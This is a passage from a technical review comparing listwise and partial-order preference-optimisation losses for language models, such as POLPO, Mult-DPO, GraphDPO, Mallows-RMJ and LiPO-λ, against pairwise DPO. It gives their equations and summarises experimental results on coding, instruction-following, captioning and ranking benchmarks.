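For more general cases, Yamashita and colleagues propose Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO). It adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every complete ranking that agrees with the known comparisons, and maximises the total. They apply it to programs and other responses that must pass several automatic checks. One response ranks above another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, a relation called Pareto dominance.

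Their example has three programs and three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 only the third, and program 3 only the first. Program 1 dominates program 3, but program 2 is comparable with neither. Three complete rankings put program 1 above program 3, and their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

Program 2 drops out, leaving the usual pairwise loss. This simplification relies on independence from irrelevant alternatives, so POLPO removes the need for a complete order but keeps the other assumptions of the Plackett–Luce model. POLPO also treats the missing comparisons as unknown parts of a complete ranking. If people have no order in mind, as in the model of Li and colleagues, that interpretation is only an approximation.

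When several comparisons share a response, their joint probability under the Plackett–Luce model differs from the product of their pairwise probabilities. For example, if three responses have equal scores, each has a 1/3 probability of ranking above the other two. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/4 instead, because it treats the comparisons as independent.

Listing every ranking would take too long for large groups, so POLPO builds the total from smaller sets. Let $H(R)$ be the probability of ordering the remaining responses $R$ without violating a comparison, with $H(\varnothing)=1$. Then

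$$H(R)=\sum_{i}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_j}}\,H(R\setminus\{i\}),$$

where $i$ runs over the responses that no other member of $R$ dominates. The denominator includes all of $R$. If it included only the permitted choices, the total would always be one and there would be nothing to learn. The calculation can involve $2^K$ sets, but with 16 responses it added only 0.04–0.08% to the time of a training update in the coding experiments.

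#### Approximations

*Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) covers recommendation data in which a user likes $k$ items and all of them should rank above the remaining items. The exact likelihood has $k!$ terms, or $2^k$ after rearrangement, and Zhu, Steck and colleagues judge it infeasible to optimize even for moderate $k$. POLPO's timings suggest that this is too pessimistic for small groups, but the number of terms is a real constraint when users like dozens of items.

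Mult-DPO replaces the ranking with $k$ independent draws from all the items, each with probability proportional to its worth. Its likelihood is the chance that every liked item appears exactly once:

$$k!\prod_{i\ \text{liked}}\frac{w_i}{W},$$

where $w_i$ is an item's worth and $W$ is the total. This is not a distribution over rankings, because the same item can come up twice. Zhu and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the exact Plackett–Luce likelihood, so the loss is an upper bound on the exact one. The gap is at most $(k-1)\log(1+A/B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the total worths of the liked items and the others. With $k=1$ the gap disappears and the method is S-DPO.

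The guarantee weakens as training succeeds, because $A$ grows relative to $B$. With two liked items, the approximate likelihood can never exceed 1/2, and it approaches 1/2 only if the two have equal worth. Training therefore lowers the worth of the stronger item if its share of the total worth exceeds one half. Under the exact likelihood, training does not make the liked items more equal once they rank above everything else.

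*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which compares each response only with those it dominates. Its loss averages terms of the form $-\log\big[e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i}+\sum_{j}e^{s_j})\big]$, where $j$ runs over the responses that $i$ dominates. For a strict ranking, this loss equals the PL-DPO loss up to a constant factor, and it still corresponds to an exact likelihood if the only ties are at the bottom. With ties higher up, the fractions inside the logarithms no longer multiply to the probability of a single event in the model. Liu, Sun and colleagues accordingly call the objective "Plackett-Luce-inspired".

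Their experiments sort responses into ordered classes and put incomparable responses in the same class. Ordered classes cannot represent the three-program example, because program 2 would have to share a class with both program 1 and program 3, which belong in different classes. Sorting by the number of tests passed would put program 1 above program 2, but the tests do not establish that order.

The next table gives the probability that each method assigns to two simple sets of comparisons when all three scores are equal.

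| Method | One winner, two losers | Two winners, one loser | Plackett–Luce likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLPO | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| S-DPO and STAIF | 1/3 | Does not apply | Yes |
| Mult-DPO | 1/3 | 2/9 | Only with one winner |
| GraphDPO | 1/3 | 1/4 | Only if any ties are at the bottom |
| All-pairs DPO | 1/4 | 1/4 | Only with a single pair |

#### Results with partial orders

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on a small artificial task based on FizzBuzz, a programming exercise about divisibility. The policy had to fill in three divisors and three outputs, and each program was tested on 60 inputs. At the start, only about one program in 2.8 million was fully correct. The comparison methods used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a response for scoring above the average of its group.

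On each of three versions of the task, all five POLPO runs reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program, after about 96,000 to 100,000 samples on average. GRPO with a reward only for complete success never reached that level within 512,000 samples. With the share of tests passed as the reward, GRPO reached it in three, three and one of the five runs. In the hardest version, after 153,600 samples, GRPO with this reward passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of correctly handling 33, the only input divisible by both target numbers.

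A variant of POLPO that ranked programs by the share of tests passed needed more samples in two versions and failed in two of the five runs in the third, so the gain did not come from the likelihood alone.

On larger tasks, Yamashita and colleagues also trained models with pairwise DPO on every dominance pair and with GraphDPO's loss on the same comparisons. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model met every requirement.

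| Task | All dominance pairs | GraphDPO loss | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP programming, 0.6B-parameter model | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| MBPP programming, 4B-parameter model | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| APPS introductory programming | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 instruction following | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF instruction following | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| MathIF mathematics with constraints, thinking enabled | 31.9 | 24.8 | 33.8 |

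The evidence for POLPO is strongest on MBPP with the smaller model, where it beat pairs by 5 points and the standard deviations over three runs were 0.6 and 2.3. On IFM5 and MulDimIF, the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. The APPS figures come from one run per method. All these experiments used fresh responses and automatic checks throughout training, so they are weak evidence about fixed datasets of human rankings. POLPO also gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another.

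### Order without strength of preference

Equation 20 uses only the order of the responses. Liu, Qin and colleagues give the example of two lists with quality labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first has a clear winner and loser, while the second is nearly a three-way tie, but the loss treats them identically. This wastes information when a reward model supplies the labels. Their method, LiPO-λ, gives more weight to pairs whose labels differ more. Repeated rankings of the same responses could also reveal the strength of a preference, since responses of similar quality would be ranked in different orders, but many datasets have only one ranking per prompt.

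The second model that Tang and Feng use in RCPO, Mallows-RMJ, relies even more heavily on order. It assumes a central ranking and a dispersion $\phi$ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means that people agree more. A response with $d$ better alternatives in a set of $n$ is the first choice with probability

$$\frac{\phi^d}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{n-1}}.$$

With $\phi=0.5$ and three responses, the probabilities are $\tfrac47$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac17$, however much the responses differ in quality. The best response is four times as likely as the worst in this set, but only twice as likely if the middle one is removed. The model therefore violates independence from irrelevant alternatives, though it does not treat duplicates specially.

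To train with this ranking model, Tang and Feng estimate $\phi$ for each prompt from the entropy of the language model's output and replace the ranking model's abrupt steps with smooth logistic curves. For a pair, the loss becomes $-\log\phi(x)\,\sigma(s_l-s_w)$. Its gradient is largest when the two scores are equal and shrinks when the policy strongly disagrees with the label, whereas DPO's gradient is largest in that case. This may limit the damage from wrong labels, but it also slows the correction of serious mistakes.

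Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses ranked by a reward model. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. A judge model compares each answer with GPT-4-Turbo's answer to the same question.

| Training loss | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 |
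| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the advantage over pairwise DPO disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that longer answers account for much of that advantage. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, the three methods scored 32.6%, 35.8% and 37.2%, and the confidence intervals of the two ranking methods overlap.

Longer rankings did not clearly help. With Mallows-RMJ and five responses, the unadjusted win rate was 51.2% using only the best response, 53.0% using the top two, 52.6% using the top three and 51.1% using the top four, which determines the full ranking. The standard errors were about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower positions are harder to judge and so add noise.

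## Tests of whole rankings against pairs

A ranking fixes the order of every pair in it, so all-pairs DPO and the ranking loss can train on the same information and differ only in how they weight it. Some comparisons give the pairwise method less data, such as a single pair from each ranking. In those comparisons, PL-DPO may do better because of the extra data rather than the loss.

### The statistical case for whole rankings

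In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed two ways of fitting a reward model to rankings. One maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of each whole ranking. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and the reward is a linear function of known features, both methods converge to the true reward as the data grow. With enough data, fitting whole rankings gives a more precise estimate, because the pairwise method treats overlapping pairs as if they were independent.

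The size of this advantage depends on the rewards and on $K$. For $K$ equally good responses, the all-pairs method needs

$$\frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)},\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K,$$

times as many rankings to reach the same precision. (The variance formula in the paper lacks a factor of ½ in the information matrix for whole rankings. As printed, it gives the two methods different variances at $K=2$, where they are identical.) The table compares this with a method that uses one randomly chosen pair from each ranking.

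| Responses per ranking | Data needed with all pairs | Data needed with one random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 1.06 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | 1.09 times | 5.4 times |
| 8 | 1.13 times | 10.6 times |

In this case, using all the pairs instead of one matters far more than replacing the all-pairs loss with the full likelihood. Even for very long rankings, the all-pairs loss needs at most a third more data than the full likelihood.

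A precise reward estimate does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however much data there is. They propose lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data rarely cover, and they see the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy as a practical way to do this.

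These results concern linear reward models, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from a whole neural network. Four studies have compared PL-DPO with pairwise training on real models.

| Study | Date | Responses per prompt | Source of the order | Pairs in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*LiPO*) | 2024 | 8, or 3 in one test | Reward model, or people in one test | All |
| *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* | March 2026 | A chain of captions | Errors added one at a time | Top two captions only |
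| *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* | July 2026 | 4 | AI-generated scores | Number not specified |
| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* | October 2026 | 5 | Reward model | All 10 |

### Baselines with every pair

Liu and colleagues trained T5 models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and continue helpful dialogues. These models are old and fairly small by current standards. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses, had a reward model compare every pair, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning.

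The table gives results for the smaller model. The reward model and PaLM 2, a separate language model, each judged whether the trained model's output beat a reference text. Human raters instead chose the best of the three methods' outputs, and the remaining cases were ties.

| Task and judge | All-pairs DPO (%) | PL-DPO (%) | LiPO-λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reward model | 88.52 | 88.27 | 90.60 |
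| Summaries, PaLM 2 | 67.09 | 67.13 | 68.26 |
| Summaries, human choice | 19 | 16 | 40 |
| Dialogue, reward model | 91.11 | 90.61 | 92.60 |
| Dialogue, PaLM 2 | 44.80 | 43.25 | 47.90 |
| Dialogue, human choice | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| OpenAssistant, PaLM 2 | 25.48 | 23.54 | 27.10 |

PL-DPO showed no advantage over all-pairs DPO. The differences in the reward model's judgments are smaller than the 95% margins of about 0.7 points. Results for the 11-billion-parameter model were similar, with 96.00% against 96.22% on summaries. Human quality ratings on a five-point scale were also close, at 3.67 for PL-DPO and 3.63 for DPO on summaries and 3.66 for both on dialogue. OpenAssistant is the only one of these datasets in which people ranked the training responses. Its test set had 155 prompts, so the two-point gap amounts to about three prompts.

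LiPO-λ did better than both, but it is a weighted version of all-pairs DPO and does not use the Plackett–Luce likelihood. The weight on a pair is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $\psi_i$ is a response's label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its position when the responses are sorted by the policy's current scores. This is the change in discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality, from swapping the two responses. For the same difference in labels, a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets about 21 times the weight of a pair in positions 7 and 8. PL-DPO does nearly the opposite, since its largest coefficients can fall on the bottom response. Replacing either factor with a constant made LiPO-λ worse.

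All three losses improved when Liu and colleagues used more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily up to eight.

#### PRO is a different method

Liu and colleagues also state that PL-DPO is equivalent to Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, developed independently. The two methods share the product formula for rankings but put different scores into it. PRO's score is the average log-probability per token,

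$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

with no reference policy. PRO also adds an ordinary next-token loss on the best response, with a weight of $0.05(K-1)^2$, which is 0.05 for a pair and 0.8 for five responses. The LiPO experiments use implicit rewards, so they test PL-DPO and not PRO.

Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on dialogues and scored its replies with a reward model. On ordinary pairs, PRO scored 55.35 and DPO 52.75. The ranking formula cannot explain this gap, because with two responses it is the Bradley–Terry model. When they added a third response from the Alpaca model, DPO led 59.27 to 58.72, but when it came from ChatGPT, PRO led 67.97 to 64.10. Because PRO also differs from DPO in other ways, these results are weak evidence about PL-DPO.

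#### A small gain in rank correlation

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* also trained pairwise DPO on every pair from each ranking, but PL-DPO performed slightly better. Five model configurations answered the same prompts, and a reward model ranked the answers. Each training update used 16 rankings for PL-DPO or 160 pairs for pairwise DPO, so both methods covered the same data in the same number of steps.

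After training, the test ranked five fixed responses to each prompt by average log-probability per token. Spearman's correlation compares this order with the reward model's; it is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for a random order.

| Model | Before training | All-pairs DPO | PL-DPO | f-RPO, total variation | f-RPO, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0314 | 0.0996 | 0.1131 | 0.1492 | 0.1648 |
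| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.0431 | 0.0420 | 0.0471 | 0.1288 | 0.1538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4390 | 0.4480 | 0.4530 | 0.4858 | 0.4827 |

On the smallest and largest models, PL-DPO's gains over DPO are several times the standard errors over five training runs, but on the 1.5B model the gain is only about one standard error. All three gains are small in absolute terms.

The data also suited a ranking loss. The experiments kept only rankings in which neighbouring responses differed by at least 0.5 in reward, which left 2,279 of 3,854 prompts. This removed exact ties, which the Plackett–Luce loss cannot represent, and near-ties, whose order is uncertain. Before filtering, the weakest of the five configurations had produced the worst answer about 80% of the time.

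The paper's own method, f-RPO, treats training as the task of separating two distributions, one of responses in their role as the better option and one of responses in their role as the worse option. An $f$-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and each choice of divergence gives a different loss. For total variation the loss is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}w_i\Big[-\sigma(s_{(i)})+\sum_{j>i}q_{ij}\,\sigma(s_{(j)})\Big],$$

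with weights $w_i$ proportional to $K-i$ and $q_{ij}$ proportional to $j-i$, each set normalised to sum to one. The reverse-KL version replaces $-\sigma(s_{(i)})$ with $e^{-s_{(i)}}$ and $\sigma(s_{(j)})$ with $s_{(j)}$.

With three responses and equal scores, both versions of f-RPO push the responses in the proportions +0.667, +0.111 and −0.778, from top to bottom. These are close to PL-DPO's +0.667, +0.167 and −0.833, so the methods start out in almost the same direction. They diverge later because PL-DPO's push on the bottom response fades as the policy learns the ranking, while reverse KL's stays equally strong. Adding a constant to every score changes the f-RPO losses but not PL-DPO's.

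### A baseline with only the top pair

*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* reports clearer gains for PL-DPO, but the baseline had much less data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a detailed caption for each video and then edited it repeatedly, adding one error each time and keeping the earlier errors. This produced a strictly ordered chain of captions without any human ranking.

The pairwise DPO baseline used only the first two captions of each chain, which differ by a single error. A second baseline, Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), used the whole chain but treated all captions after the first as equally bad. A third used a hinge loss over all pairs, penalising the model only when a worse caption had a higher log-probability than a better one. Claude scored the trained models' captions from 1 to 10.

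| Training loss | PerceptionLM: relevance | PerceptionLM: detail | Qwen2.5-VL: relevance | Qwen2.5-VL: detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, top two captions | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 7.25 |
| MPO, order discarded | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.35 | 7.27 |
| Hinge loss, all pairs | 7.58 | 7.72 | 7.34 | 7.36 |
| PL-DPO, whole chain | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.46 | 7.40 |

MPO barely improved on DPO, so extra captions helped little without their order. The hinge loss used the order and matched or nearly matched PL-DPO on detail, but did worse on relevance. It is not a substitute for all-pairs DPO, because it has no effect on a pair once the pair is in the right order. The study has no all-pairs DPO baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Plackett–Luce likelihood.

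In a human evaluation with 100 videos per comparison, people preferred PL-DPO's captions to DPO's 56% of the time and to MPO's 53%. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 56–44 would occur in about 27% of such tests. People preferred PL-DPO to DPO 61% of the time when DPO trained on simpler pairs with injected errors instead of the chains, but that comparison changes both the data and the loss.

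Performance generally rose with the number of captions in the chain. It also depended on training the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the video. On Qwen2.5-VL, PL-DPO and DPO scored 7.34 and 7.33 for relevance with the encoder frozen, and 7.46 and 7.35 with it trainable.

All the preference methods in the study added a next-token loss with a weight of 0.1. Without it, the models lost their ability to generate text. The ranking loss controls only differences between scores, so it can't prevent this.

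PL-DPO's advantage was smaller on outside benchmarks. On VDC, which tests whether questions can be answered correctly from the generated captions, PerceptionLM's accuracy was 44.5% with PL-DPO and 43.6% with DPO. Qwen2.5-VL's was 45.3% with PL-DPO and 45.4% with DPO.

### Rankings with errors

Longer rankings give annotators and reward models more chances to make mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* addresses this by imagining an adversary who can move a share $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking $\tau$ to any other ranking of the same responses. The resulting loss is

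$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(\tau)+\rho\max_{\tau'}\ell(\tau'),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary PL-DPO loss. Since the worst ranking runs from the lowest current score to the highest, a single sort finds it without checking all $K!$ rankings.

In the earlier example with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 for A, B and C, the recorded ranking has a loss of 1.383 and its reverse has a loss of 2.283. With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss is 1.428, and the upward push on A falls from 0.563 to 0.485. The extra term always pushes against the order the policy currently favours, so it discourages confident scores. For a pair the policy already orders correctly, the robust loss is the same as the conservative DPO loss.

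The offline experiments used four responses per prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset, with some training rankings deliberately corrupted. The test used uncorrupted rankings and measured Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training rankings | 0.6B: DPO | 0.6B: PL-DPO | 0.6B: robust | 8B: DPO | 8B: PL-DPO | 8B: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
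| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response first in 40% | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong response first in all | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Here 0.6B and 8B are Qwen3 models, and the robust loss uses $\rho=0.05$. On clean data, PL-DPO beat DPO on the larger model but not on the smaller one. The gap of 0.010 on the smaller model is probably noise, because the paper gives 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another for the same model with clean labels and the robust loss at $\rho=0.10$. The gap of 0.046 on the larger model is less likely to be noise, and Qwen2.5-7B had a similar gap, scoring 0.390 with PL-DPO and 0.333 with DPO.

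PL-DPO was also more robust when every ranking had the wrong response in first place. The other three responses keep their true order, so at least three of the six pairs remain correct. All-pairs DPO could learn from those pairs, but a baseline that compared only the top response with another could not. The paper describes its baseline only as using "chosen–rejected comparisons", so pairs missing from the baseline may explain part of the difference.

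The correction needs careful tuning. On clean data, raising $\rho$ to 0.5 cut the smaller model's τ to 0.126.

### Ranking responses and writing them

Kendall's τ and Spearman's correlation measure how a policy scores existing texts. Users see the texts the policy writes, which may not improve when its rankings do.

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, PL-DPO improved the rank correlation of every model. GPT-4.1 mini also compared each model's answers from before and after training. PL-DPO won 68.9% of comparisons with Llama 3B and 56.5% with Qwen 1.5B, but only 51.3% with Gemma 2B and 48.6% with Llama 8B. The total-variation version of f-RPO won between 55.3% and 94.8%. This test did not include pairwise DPO, so it cannot show whether the small gain in rank correlation led to better answers.

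The better method can depend even on which measure of ranking is used. On Qwen2.5-7B, the total-variation method had a higher rank correlation than PL-DPO, but PL-DPO identified the best response more often (30.5% of cases against 28.4%).

The online experiments in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* come closer to testing how longer rankings affect writing. During training, the policy generated either two responses to each prompt, for pairwise DPO, or four, for PL-DPO, and a reward model ranked them. The table shows the gain in the reward model's score over the starting model and, in brackets, how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred one.

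| Model and correction | Two responses | Four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, none | +252.5 (7.8%) | +261.5 (5.9%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, $\rho=0.02$ | +333.0 (10.2%) | +350.1 (10.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B, none | +482.1 (25.0%) | +467.0 (23.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B, $\rho=0.05$ | +584.6 (27.7%) | +610.7 (28.9%) |

Without the correction, four responses brought no consistent gain over two, and GPT-4 judged the results slightly worse on both models. With the correction, four responses did best, but two scored nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from the correction rather than the longer rankings. The table uses the best-performing value of $\rho$ for each model, which favours the corrected method.
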